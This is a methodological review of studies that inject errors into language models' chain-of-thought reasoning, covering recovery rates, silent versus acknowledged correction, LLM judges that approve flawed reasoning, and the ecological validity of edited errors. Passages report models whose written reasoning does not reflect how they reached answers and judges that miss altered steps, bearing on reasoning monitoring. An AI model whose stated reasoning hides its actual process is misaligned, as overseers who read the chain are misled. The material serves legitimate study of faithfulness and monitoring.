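Recovery rate doesn't measure how many of a model's recoveries are faithful. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed by only 11 points in recovery rate, but almost two thirds of GPT-4's recoveries were faithful, compared with about one in 25 of Claude's.

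Yee and colleagues also changed the surrounding text to see whether both kinds of recovery would respond in the same way. In one experiment, they replaced ten random characters before the error, leaving the numbers alone, to suggest that the text might contain mistakes. On GSM8K, this raised Claude's overall recovery rate from 69.5 to 98.6 percent but lowered its faithful recoveries from 3.2 to 1.4 percent. The same noise raised GPT-4's faithful recoveries from 51.8 to 69.2 percent. In another experiment, they asked the model to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. Claude's faithful recoveries rose to 15.9 percent, while its overall rate rose only to 76.8 percent.

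They conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. This is plausible, but they observed only the models' text, and the effects differed between models. The results do show that an experimenter can greatly raise the recovery rate without making the written reasoning more accurate.

### Sorting continuations into three classes

Reading every continuation by hand is slow, and Yee and colleagues could not build an accurate automatic system to do it. Jia and Mu had more than 21,000 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, and used another language model as a judge to sort them into silent bypass, self-correction and propagation.

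They first tried a keyword rule that counted a continuation as self-correction if it contained words such as "wait" or "actually". But some of the injected text also contained such words, and the rule missed cases in which the model took a shortcut to the correct answer without comment. They therefore gave the unclear cases to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Its prompt included the original step, the edited step, the continuation, the correct answer and the tested model's answer.

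Under the judge's labels, Gemma-2-9B bypassed 94.5 percent of the errors on GSM8K, corrected 1.6 percent and propagated 3.9 percent. Under the keyword rule, the bypass share was only 41 percent. Most of the edits were operator swaps, which may have left the correct result in place and made some of these bypasses very easy.

The line between bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu had the judge re-sort all 15,336 continuations from their three test sets that they had not classed as propagation, using four versions of the prompt. The share classed as bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. The difficult cases are those where the model uses the correct value but never mentions the wrong one. The original prompt told the judge to count these as self-correction, although Jia and Mu's own definition makes them bypasses.

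The share of propagation could not vary across the four prompts, because the judge did not reassess the continuations already labelled as propagation. Better evidence for that label comes from two human annotators, who independently read 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels.

| Comparison | All three classes | Propagation or not |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 97.4% agreement | 100% agreement |
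| Between the annotators' consensus and the published labels | 76.0% agreement | 96.2% agreement |

In most of the disagreements with the published labels, the study had labeled a continuation self-correction and the annotators considered it a silent bypass. This happened with 86 of 119 continuations labeled self-correction, so the published figures overstate how often the model corrected itself. The GSM8K figures are largely accurate, since the annotators agreed with 98.6 percent of the labels there. The prompt that had produced the 89.2 percent figure came closest to the annotators' judgments overall.

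The annotators also found that the scoring program had misread some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. They rejected 14 of the 35 propagation labels in a sample drawn to check them for this reason, usually because the program had picked up a stray letter "A". The 40.9 percent propagation rate on that test is therefore probably too high. In a small random sample of 25 continuations, the annotators found propagation in 6, compared with 11 in the published labels.

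Even when the program correctly reads a wrong answer, the injected error may not be the cause, since the model could have made a new mistake. Jia and Mu tested this by measuring how much of the text unique to the edited step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K the average was 38 percent for propagation and 27 percent for bypass. This suggests that the wrong answers often come from the edit, but the gap is too small to show whether the edit caused any particular wrong answer.

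### Recovering from an error and finding one when asked

All of these scores measure how a model handles errors while it is solving a problem. Finding an error in a finished chain on request is a different task, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

Von Recum and colleagues tested both. For the second task they used BIG-Bench Mistake, which asks a model to name the first wrong step in a chain, and found that accuracy varied a lot with the kind of reasoning. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 was correct 44.0 percent of the time, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, 89.4 percent. On chains that sort words alphabetically, the reasoning model scored only 30.7 percent, slightly below GPT-4's 35.0 percent.

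*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) examined whether models notice errors while still writing. Four open models solved math problems and stated after each step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Their average confidence at their own first mistake was still between 95.1 and 99.9 percent, depending on the model.

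Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step. The models reached the correct answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the text gave 10 percent rather than 95. So they could sometimes repair an error that their stated confidence had not reflected. The experiment also used matching prefixes without errors. Inserting the same doubt after correct steps lowered accuracy by up to 22.8 percentage points, a harm that a test using only faulty prefixes would have missed.

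A model's internal activations may also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether a chain was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, it would rank the correct one higher about 95 percent of the time. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for incorrect ones. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the internal signal to fix the errors, and all failed.

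### An audit of automated judges

Error injection can also test a model used only to check reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* applies it to the CoT-Pass@k score. The older Pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts at a problem gives the correct answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires a judge model to approve the reasoning, so that lucky guesses do not count.

The experiment used 720 correct solutions to math problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and four faulty versions of each. Three models judged every version three times, and the majority of each model's verdicts counted as its decision. The table shows how often each judge accepted the solution. R1-distill is the judge originally used for CoT-Pass@k.

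| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.6 (%) | R1-distill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| One number changed mid-chain, answer still correct | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still correct | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Final answer changed everywhere in the solution | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

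Rejection rates again need to be compared with the rate for unedited solutions, which contain no error. V4-Flash rejected 6.9 percent of the solutions with a changed number and 7.1 percent of the unedited ones, so there is no sign that it detected the changes.

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. They rejected fewer when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though this version contains more errors. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill was stricter with the consistent version, but it still accepted most wrong answers of either kind.

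The changed number was a hard test for the judges. On four of the five problem sets, the typical solution was at least 12,000 tokens long, and the program altered a single number somewhere in the middle. The text after it stayed the same, so the later steps could continue with the correct value. The experimenters did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered to those steps, and a lenient judge might dismiss it as a typing mistake. Length cannot fully explain why the judges missed the change, because they also missed it in the Portuguese exam solutions, which were typically about 3,700 tokens long.

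The audit does not show that every automated judge is unreliable. Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 a reference solution with each chain it checked. In a test on chains with known labels, Claude found the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty chains and cleared 97 of 100 correct ones. Jia and Mu's judge had an even easier task, because its prompt identified the edited step and it only had to decide how the model had responded.

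## Natural errors, ecological validity and the argument for realistic edits

Every score in the previous section measures how a model handles a mistake that someone else put into its reasoning. In ordinary use, the model has to handle natural errors, the mistakes it makes in its own unedited output. Some experimenters therefore choose edits that resemble natural errors, hoping their results will also apply to them.

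Zhang and colleagues write that their numeric slips and operator swaps simulate failures they had observed in the model's own output, "ensuring the ecological validity of our experiment". But they don't say how many failures they looked at, how they sorted them, or what share were numeric slips or wrong operators. Qwen2.5-7B got 377 of 7,473 GSM8K problems wrong in their tests, so they could have catalogued its mistakes by kind. They break these failures down only by the number of steps in the solution.

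They present only one error as a model's own, 125 × 8 = 1005. The correct product is 1000, so the answer is off by 5, like the slips in their examples. They show no chain in which a model chose the inverse operator unprompted. The edits may well resemble the model's own mistakes, but one example is not enough to show it.

### Ecological validity and three other kinds

An experiment's ecological validity is the extent to which its results hold in the conditions the experimenter wants to learn about. Zhang and colleagues use prefixes with an edited step to learn about chains in which the model has made its own mistake. The table compares ecological validity with three other kinds of validity.

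| Kind of validity | Question | How an error-injection study could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Did the manipulation cause the result in the cases studied? | Accuracy falls because of random sampling, but the experimenter blames the injected error |
| Construct | Does the score measure the intended property? | The experimenter reports recoveries as self-correction, but most are silent bypasses |
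| External | Does the result hold for other subjects, tasks and settings? | A result from one small model on school problems fails for larger models |
| Ecological | Does the result hold for the conditions of interest? | The model recovers from injected slips but not from its own |

*How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* gives three criteria for internal validity: the cause comes before the effect, the two vary together, and no other plausible explanation accounts for the effect. An experimenter who injects an error knows it came before the continuation, and can check whether accuracy varies with it by comparing edited and unedited chains. Ruling out other explanations takes more work, which is why the clean-prefix control matters.

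Construct validity concerns the score itself. According to *Mapping validity and validation in modelling for interdisciplinary research*, methodology textbooks use several names for it, including "internal validity", so readers may need to check what a study means by that term.

External and ecological validity are harder to keep apart. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) note in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that some researchers use the terms interchangeably, while others treat ecological validity as a necessary part of external validity. The two differ when a result holds widely but only for edited text. If a dozen models recovered from injected errors on four test sets, the finding would generalize well across models and problems, but it would not show whether those models recover from their own mistakes.

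### How the term changed its meaning

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a much narrower meaning. He used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses, such as a pattern of light on the retina, and an object in the environment. If the correlation is high, the cue is a good guide to the object. Ecological validity in this sense is a number that describes a cue rather than an experiment.

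Brunswik had a separate method for making results generalize, which he called representative design. Psychologists already tried to sample people who represent a population, and he wanted them to sample stimuli, tasks and situations in the same way, from the conditions that the results should apply to. He called these conditions the target ecology. A researcher has to specify them first and then explain how the experiment represents them.

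Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and ecological validity came to mean that an experiment resembles real life. In 1976, Ulric Neisser used the term to warn that an artificial situation may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways. A year later, Urie Bronfenbrenner proposed that a study is ecologically valid if its subjects experience an environment with the properties the investigator assumes it has, even if it doesn't resemble real life. By this standard, an unfamiliar laboratory room suits a study of how children behave in a strange situation, but not one of how they behave at home.

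Holleman and colleagues object that researchers now use the term "ecological validity" mostly to praise or dismiss experiments, and seldom say which definition or conditions they mean. They trace the problem to an 1899 dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments on learning, in which he put hungry cats in boxes that they could open with a latch. Wesley Mills protested that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was unsuitable about them.

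Holleman and colleagues find the same vagueness in current work. In one study, pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers wrote that they could not generalize to any given "real-world interaction", as if this were one well-defined kind of behavior. Holleman and colleagues would prefer that researchers name the situation, such as baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, and compare results across situations.

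Other fields have the same difficulty. In medicine, *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* notes that trials often do not describe the population and setting for which they claim to be valid. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a review of articles from 2013 to 2025, found that ten studies, or 14.1 percent of its sample, used "ecological" mainly to mean real-world relevance.

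Zhang and colleagues do better than this criticism suggests, because they name a fairly specific target, the unaided errors of one model on one kind of problem. Representative design would also require them to describe those errors, and they don't. A study that followed Brunswik would draw a random sample of the model's mistakes, describe them, and choose edits to match.

Brunswik's original correlation could also be applied here, with the recovery rate for injected errors as the cue and the rate for natural errors as the object. One would then measure how closely the two correlate across models. Under Bronfenbrenner's definition, one would instead check whether the model treats the inserted step as its own work, as the experimenter assumes. A later section covers experiments on this second question.

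Neuropsychologists want to know whether test scores predict how patients manage in daily life. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* gives a common definition of ecological validity as a predictive relationship between test performance and real-world behavior. It uses the word verisimilitude for how closely a test's demands resemble those of everyday life, and notes that people assess this by judgment, not by empirical indicators. Zhang and colleagues appeal to resemblance, but to learn about natural errors from injected ones, they need results on injected errors to predict results on natural ones.

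### Five ways an injected error can resemble a natural one

An injected error can resemble the model's own errors in some of the following ways but not others.

- **Category** is the kind of mistake, such as a miscalculation, a wrong operation or a misread question.
- **Surface form** is how the mistake looks on the page, including the size of the wrong number, its format and the wording around it.
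- **Frequency** is how large a share of the model's mistakes belong to this kind.
- **Place** is where the mistake occurs, both in which problems and at which steps.
- **Probability under the model** is how likely the model is to write exactly this mistake after exactly this text.

An experimenter might write 7 + 5 = 13 into the reasoning of a model that sometimes makes mistakes in large multiplications but never in this sum.

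| Kind of resemblance | Does 7 + 5 = 13 match the model's own errors? |
|---|---|
| Category | Yes, it is a miscalculation |
| Surface form | Yes, the result is a whole number, close to the correct one and in the usual format |
| Frequency | Miscalculations in general are common, but wrong one-digit sums are not |
| Place | No, the model goes wrong at large multiplications |
| Probability under the model | No, it is close to zero |

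The model never gets 7 + 5 wrong on its own, so this error has no natural recovery rate, even though the edited line would probably look realistic to someone who read only that line. The experimenter has to assume that the error represents other mistakes. That assumption may not hold, because the skill that keeps the model from getting the sum wrong also lets it redo the sum, whereas natural errors tend to occur where the model's skill is weak.

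An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90 percent of a model's steps are easy, with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and 10 percent are hard, with an error rate of 20 percent. Suppose also that the model rechecks half of all wrong steps, and that rechecks of easy and hard steps fail at those same rates.

| Errors | Share in hard steps | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injected into random steps | 10% | 49% |
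| Natural | 96% | 40% |

The model's recovery rate is nine points higher for injected errors than for natural ones, even if each injected error looks exactly like something the model might write. The gap is larger if the model tends to repeat its own mistake when it rechecks. An experimenter could close the gap by choosing steps for injection in proportion to how often the model gets them wrong.

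In Zhang and colleagues' data, natural errors cluster in problems with longer solutions. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 9 of 786 problems with two-step solutions (1 percent) but on 19 of 58 problems with eight-step solutions (33 percent). Zhang and colleagues injected errors into solutions of two to four steps, but problems with solutions of that length account for fewer than half of the 377 wrong answers.

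Frequency matters when a study combines several kinds of edit. If R_c is the recovery rate for errors of kind c, and w_c is the share of that kind among all the errors, then the overall rate is

R = Σ w_c · R_c.

Suppose a model recovers from 80 percent of slips and 40 percent of operator swaps. If nine in ten of its natural errors are slips and the rest are operator swaps, it recovers from 76 percent of its natural errors. An experimenter who injected equal numbers of both would report 60 percent. One who injected four swaps for every slip, roughly the mix in Jia and Mu's GSM8K runs, would report 48 percent. A catalogue of natural errors would supply the correct weights, so the experimenter could reweight the results without rerunning the experiment.

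Probability under the model is a much finer measure than frequency, since it refers to one particular mistake in one particular context. It is also hard to estimate by counting. If a model gets 7 + 5 right in all of 1,000 samples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples). If the experimenter can see the model's probabilities, it is easier to read off the probability of a wrong answer such as 13 directly. A model that always picks the most probable token will never write 13 there unless 13 is the most probable token.

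Few edits meet all five conditions. The "10.41722 students" from Misra and colleagues, for instance, has a realistic size but not a realistic format. A wrong step sampled from the tested model would meet all five, but it would be a natural error, and the experimenter would have to wait for the model to make one.

### What software testers learned about artificial bugs

Software testers face the same choice. To measure how well a set of tests catches bugs, they need code with known bugs. Real bugs are scarce, so they use tools that make small changes to correct code. Each changed version is called a mutant, and the testers count how many mutants the tests detect.

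In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) asked whether this count predicts how well the tests detect real faults. Their rules replaced a whole-number constant C with 0, 1, −1, C + 1 or C − 1, and an operator with another of the same class. These edits closely resemble the numeric slip and the operator swap. Two more rules reversed the condition in an "if" or "while" statement and deleted a statement.

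Andrews and colleagues applied the rules to eight programs. One, a 5,905-line European Space Agency program called Space, came with 38 real faults that its developers and other researchers had found. For the other seven, which were much smaller, ten people had written faults by hand and tried to make them as realistic as possible. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases and measured what share of the faults and of the mutants each set detected.

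In the program Space, the typical test set detected 76 percent of the real faults and 75 percent of the mutants. In the other programs, the share of mutants detected was on average 22 percentage points higher than the share of handwritten faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the handwritten faults were unusually hard to detect. On average, 14 percent of the available test cases exposed a given real fault in Space, while only 3.5 percent exposed a given handwritten fault.

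The original experimenters partly caused this by discarding every fault that 350 or more test cases detected. So the faults people designed to be realistic were a worse guide to real faults than those generated by four mechanical rules. But only one of the programs had real faults, and it was also by far the largest, so the comparison needed repeating.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) did this on a larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added a test that exposed it. If the extended set also detected more mutants, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. A tester who tries to detect more mutants then has some chance of catching that fault too.

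They found coupling for 73 percent of the faults. Another 10 percent would have needed stronger or additional rules. In one of these, a developer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 17 percent.

When the added test ran no new code, the mutants coupled to real faults came more often from changed comparisons, changed logical operators and deleted statements than from other mutation rules. Changes to constants and arithmetic operators, the rules most like the edits in reasoning experiments, were not among the most common sources.

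Rules that suit one kind of program can also fail on another. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that existing rules could fully reproduce only 20 percent of the bugs in collections from deep-learning programs. The figure rises to 43 percent without two collections that the rules or the tool did not cover.

An alternative is to imitate a particular real fault. The tool described in *IBIR* (2020) reads a bug report and injects faults based on it. These faults behaved more like the reported bug than ordinary mutants did, but many still had little in common with it.

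These studies measure resemblance by whether the same tests detect an injected fault and a real one, regardless of how the code looks. The equivalent for language models would be to compare how the same model continues after natural and injected errors. Testers could make their comparison only after someone had collected real faults, and Zhang and colleagues published no comparable collection of natural errors for Qwen2.5-7B.

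### The argument in three premises

The case for realistic edits can now be set out in full.

1. The experiment aims to predict what a model does after a natural error.
2. What the model does depends on the properties of the error.
3. The injected errors share the properties that matter.

Therefore, the recovery rate for injected errors is a good estimate of the rate for natural ones.

To see that the conclusion follows, let x be a prefix that ends in an error and r(x) the probability that the model recovers from it. The natural recovery rate is the average of r(x) over the prefixes in which the model made the mistake, and the measured rate is its average over the edited prefixes. Premise 2 says that r(x) depends only on certain properties s(x), so that

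r(x) = g(s(x))

for some function g. Premise 3 says that these properties are distributed in the same way among natural and injected errors. The two averages must then be equal.

The argument depends on premise 2 more than it seems to. If a model recovered equally often from every error, any edit would give the right recovery rate, realistic or not. Making edits realistic in a given property helps only to the extent that recovery varies with that property. If the size of an error makes no difference to recovery, for example, then matching the size of natural errors gains nothing. The next section reviews the evidence on which properties affect recovery.

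Premise 3 is the most demanding because it covers every property that matters, including those nobody has thought of. But it does not require the model to have written the error, because the model computes the same probabilities from identical prefixes, whoever wrote them.

If a model responds differently to natural and injected errors, the cause must be a difference in the texts or the problems. Both the wrong step and everything before it may differ. A natural error may follow a confused passage or a misread question, while an experimenter usually inserts an error into a chain that was correct up to that point.

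An experimenter who only wants to rank models can tolerate some lack of realism in the injected errors, provided it affects all the models about equally. If the errors overstated recovery by ten points for every model, the ranking would still be correct even though the rates were too high. The effect can be unequal if, for instance, being off by 5 is a typical mistake for one model but not for another.

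### When the experiment has a different aim

Zhang and colleagues need premise 1 because of how they use their results. They built a correction system called ASCoT, which checks the steps of a model's own chain and has the riskiest ones corrected. The risk of step k is

R = I(k) × (1 − Q),

where Q is a score for the quality of the step and I(k) is a weight that grows with its position in the chain. They fitted I(k) to their injection results, in which later errors did more harm. But the system works on natural errors, so if position affects those differently, it will check the wrong steps.

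They also report indirect evidence on this. When they replaced the position weights with equal weights, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K fell from 86.9 to 84.3 percent, so the position weights seem to help with natural errors too. But they might help only because models make more mistakes in later steps, in which case the result wouldn't show whether a late mistake does more harm than an early one.

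Jia and Mu reject premise 1 for their own study and call their intervention "non-naturalistic by design". One of their edits abruptly asserts that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus, which they point out no model would write spontaneously. To test whether the chain constrains the answer, they need to change only the chain, so internal validity matters more to them than realism.

On GSM8K, however, they changed numbers and swapped operators, as Zhang and colleagues did. One study describes these edits as ecologically valid and the other as deliberately unnatural. Both descriptions are defensible, because ecological validity depends on both the edit and what a researcher wants to infer from it.

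Realism still matters when a study's aim is causal. Jia and Mu draw conclusions about monitoring, where a person or program reads a model's reasoning chain to see what the model is doing, and those chains are mostly unedited. If a model ignores an edit because it looks out of place, the chain may seem to affect the answer less than it normally does. They partly address this problem by showing that wrong answers tend to reuse words from the edited step, so models do not treat the edits purely as noise.

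They also suggest that the edited step can stand in for wrong text that reaches a model from elsewhere, such as a tool's output, a retrieved document, another AI agent's work, reasoning that a person has edited, or text planted by an attacker. Models now often work in settings where errors come from these sources. In those cases, whether the edits resemble the model's own mistakes would not matter.

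But this use needs its own evidence of ecological validity. A tool's output usually reaches the model in a separate, labeled block, and an error in it might be a missing value or a figure from the wrong year. Jia and Mu change a number in the middle of the model's own reasoning. That closely matches reasoning that a person has edited, but it less closely matches a faulty tool or document, and they do not test those cases directly.

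Yee and colleagues instead ask whether faithful and unfaithful recovery have different mechanisms. They needed errors that were easy to notice, and realism was secondary. Some of their edits were off by exactly 101, as few natural slips would be.

So premise 1 is true of some error-injection studies and false of others, and either kind can be sound. Problems arise when a reader treats a rate from a causal experiment as a forecast of ordinary performance, or when experimenters defend an edit as realistic without saying what they want to predict.

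### Why experimenters inject errors instead of collecting them

Studying natural errors is the obvious way to predict what happens after them. Software testers could also study real faults, but they commonly use artificial ones because real faults are hard to extract and reproduce (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014, *Defects4J*). For language models, injection has three main advantages.

When an error is injected, the experimenter knows where it is. To find a natural error, someone has to read the chain and decide which step first went wrong, and both people and automated judges can misjudge this. Looking only at chains that ended in a wrong answer guarantees that each one contains an error, but it also excludes every chain in which the model recovered, so the recovery rate is zero by construction.

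Errors collected only from chains that ended in wrong answers overrepresent those the model rarely recovers from. Cutting the chains off after the error and letting the model continue again only partly corrects this bias. Suppose a model recovers 80 percent of the time from half of its errors and 20 percent of the time from the other half, which makes 50 percent overall. Chains with the harder errors are four times as likely to end in a wrong answer, so they make up four fifths of the collection. When the model continues from these chains, it will recover only 32 percent of the time instead of 50. An unbiased sample also has to include mistakes from chains that ended correctly, and finding those means checking the reasoning behind many correct answers.

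An experimenter who injects an error also has a correct version of the same chain and can run the model from both. For a natural error, someone has to write the correct version, and there may be several ways to repair the faulty step. The repair is also an edit, with the same risk of looking out of place.

Just and colleagues show how much work it takes to build such pairs from real material. They began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Only 836 of these yielded program versions that compiled, and in 437 of those they could reproduce the fault with a test. Two people then independently reviewed each fix by hand to separate the repair from unrelated changes. That left 357 pairs, or 30 percent of the original changes.

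Finally, injection lets the experimenter change one thing at a time, while natural errors differ in several ways at once. Long problems have more late steps and are also harder, so comparing early and late natural errors would partly mean comparing easy and hard problems. An experimenter can instead put the same slip at the beginning and the end of the same chain, or vary only its size, as Yee and colleagues did. Any difference in recovery then comes from the position or the size, apart from random variation.

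Injection also lets researchers produce as many errors as they need, which matters more as models improve. Qwen2.5-7B failed on about 5 percent of its GSM8K problems, and a stronger model might make only a few mistakes on that benchmark. Researchers could collect a larger number of natural errors by using harder problems, but they would then be studying different problems.

These advantages all strengthen internal validity, but someone still has to show separately that the results carry over to natural errors. A modest number of natural errors can be enough for this. Andrews and colleagues had only 38 real faults in the program Space, and used them to check the results from more than a thousand mutants. A random sample of 100 natural errors is enough to estimate a recovery rate near 50 percent to within about 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and a sample of 400 is enough to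 estimate it to within about 5.

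## Does the kind of error change the outcome?

The argument for injecting realistic errors holds only if recovery depends on the properties of the error. In experiments, recovery varies with the size of the error and with how much of the correct information remains in the text. It varies even more with how hard the problem is for the model. Differences in procedure also affect the results. Two studies of the same model on the same test set report wrong-answer rates that differ by a factor of three.

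### The size of a slip and the number it changes

In 2024, Yee and colleagues compared numerical errors of 1 and 101 in otherwise matching chains of reasoning. All three models they tested recovered more often from the larger error on all four sets of word problems. The table gives the recovery rates on GSM8K.

| Model | Number raised by 1 (%) | Number raised by 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 97.8 |
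| Claude 3 Opus | 67.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.7 | 79.3 |

The researchers had expected the models to recover more often from larger errors, because these should be easier to notice. GPT-4's results fit this explanation, since its faithful recoveries, in which it showed in writing that it had noticed the error, rose from 50.7 to 81.1 percent. Claude's faithful recoveries fell slightly, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent, so nearly all of its additional recoveries came without any such written sign.

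The size of a slip can also affect which model looks more robust. On ASDiv, another of the four sets, Claude recovered from small slips more often than Llama (64.3 percent against 55.2), but Llama recovered more often from large ones (91.3 percent against 86.2). With only 196 and 241 chains, either gap could be due to chance. Still, on every set, Llama's recovery rate rose much more than Claude's when the slip was larger, so slips of an unrealistic size do not affect all models' results equally.

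In a second experiment, run only on GPT-4, Yee and colleagues changed numbers by at most 3 and varied which number they changed.

| Problem set | Copying error (%) | Calculation error (%) | Propagated calculation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| ASDiv | 97.5 | 74.3 | 52.7 |
| SVAMP | 97.7 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| GSM8K | 95.0 | 78.6 | 26.5 |

GPT-4 almost always recovered when the correct number appeared earlier in the text. When the wrong number appeared twice, it recovered about half the time or less. Part of that last drop may occur because the model resumes the reasoning at a later point in that case. But the first two columns differ by around 20 points, even though both cover cases with a single wrong number of the same size.

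"Numeric slip" is therefore too broad a category to predict recovery. For instance, the numeric edit that Zhang and colleagues describe covers both copying and calculation errors. Two experimenters could follow their description exactly and get different recovery rates because one happened to change more copied numbers.

Yee and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 makes such errors unaided. They read 200 of its faulty chains and excluded those with an ambiguous question or an arguably correct answer, which left 74. In seven of these, GPT-4 had made a calculation error and carried it forward, which they took as preliminary evidence that their injected errors occur naturally. The other 67 chains had different problems, and recovery from calculation errors may be a poor guide to recovery from those.

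### Wrong arithmetic compared with other disruptions

Aravindan and Kejriwal compared a wider range of edits on 13 models, using 100 GSM8K problems for each kind of edit. They gave every model both the correct partial solution and the edited one, so the drops in accuracy they report account for problems that a model fails anyway.

Their five edits were:

- **Wrong arithmetic** gives an equation a false result.
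- **Changed units** states a correct result in an unexpected unit, such as 8 × 30 minutes = 14,400 seconds.
- **False authority** keeps the correct equation but adds that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.
- **Skipped steps** leaves out part of the solution and asks for the answer at once.
- **Extra steps** mixes irrelevant remarks into a correct solution.

| Edit | Average drop, 13 models (points) | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.2 |
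|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 18.0 | 56 | 35 | 7 |
| Changed units | 8.6 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| False authority | 2.8 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Extra steps | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Wrong arithmetic did by far the most harm on average. The score of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 95 to 39 percent, while GPT 5.2's fell only from 99 to 92. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems. Even with correct partial solutions, Llama 3.1 8B's score ranged from 87 to 96 percent across the five comparisons.

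Only the first edit replaces a correct value with a wrong one. A change of units keeps the right quantity in a form that a model can convert back. The false claim about the author appears next to the correct equation. The last two edits need not contain any false statement about the problem. The ranking therefore agrees with Yee and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 recovers more easily when the text still contains the correct value.

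The size of the injected errors also varied widely. In one problem the edit changed 56 to 54, and GPT-4o-mini carried the error through to a wrong answer. In another it changed 33 to 89, and Gemini 3 Flash's output labeled this a typo and corrected it. These are single examples from different models, but if size affects recovery as much as Yee and colleagues found, the 18-point average combines errors that are easy to notice with ones that are hard to notice.

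For larger models, the kind of edit made less difference. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line for each kind of edit, relating a model's size to the share of its accuracy that it kept. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 0.19 in that share for wrong arithmetic, 0.07 for changed units and at most 0.03 for the others. They had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the slopes are approximate. In the table, GPT 5.2 likewise lost about as much accuracy from changed units as from wrong arithmetic.

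The ranking may not hold outside school mathematics. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports that irrelevant steps, or steps taken from another question, did more harm than single factual errors. These two edits lowered a score for the value of the reasoning by 27 to 51 percent. That score doesn't measure accuracy, so the results don't directly contradict each other. It may also be harder to tell which steps belong to a medical question than to a word problem in which every number has a role.

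None of these comparisons isolates the two edits most common in arithmetic studies, the numeric slip and the operator swap. In Jia and Mu's GSM8K runs with Gemma-2-9B, number changes propagated 8.6 percent of the time and operator swaps 2.6 percent. But the difference may not be due to the operators, because their program may have left the correct result in place after a swap. When the result is recalculated, a swap usually produces a larger error than a slip. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which tests whether a model's internal activity reveals errors, includes wrong operators partly for this reason, and treats errors of 1 as the hardest to spot from the text. A fair comparison would need slips and swaps that produce errors of the same size.

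### Difficulty matters more, but the 98.8 percent figure overstates it

Jia and Mu argue that the kind of edit matters far less than how hard the task is for the model. Their original runs could not show this, because they used number and operator edits only on GSM8K and text edits only on the harder test sets. A text edit is a false statement in words, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. They later added the missing combinations, including number edits on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often errors propagated with Gemma-2-9B.

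| Edit | GSM8K (%) | Multistep arithmetic (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| Text | 6.5 | 18.6 | 12.1 |

The 60.6-point rise is strong evidence that difficulty matters, since the kind of edit stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise, from about 12 to about 78 percent. The MMLU results also support this, because all its subjects use the same question format and Jia and Mu applied the same five text edits to each. Propagation ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts. Gemma answered 93 percent of the psychology questions correctly but only 36 percent of those in college mathematics, where errors propagated 52.2 percent of the time.

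But the table also shows that the kind of error can have a large effect. On multistep arithmetic, edits to numbers and operators propagated 45.9 points more often than edits to text, but on GSM8K they propagated slightly less often.

Jia and Mu nevertheless attribute 98.8 percent of the explained deviance to difficulty and only 0.8 percent to the kind of edit. Deviance measures how poorly a statistical model's predictions fit the outcomes. They used such a model to predict propagation in 28,584 continuations, adding one variable at a time and measuring how much deviance each removed. The remaining 0.4 percent came from the interaction, which is how much the effect of kind depends on difficulty.

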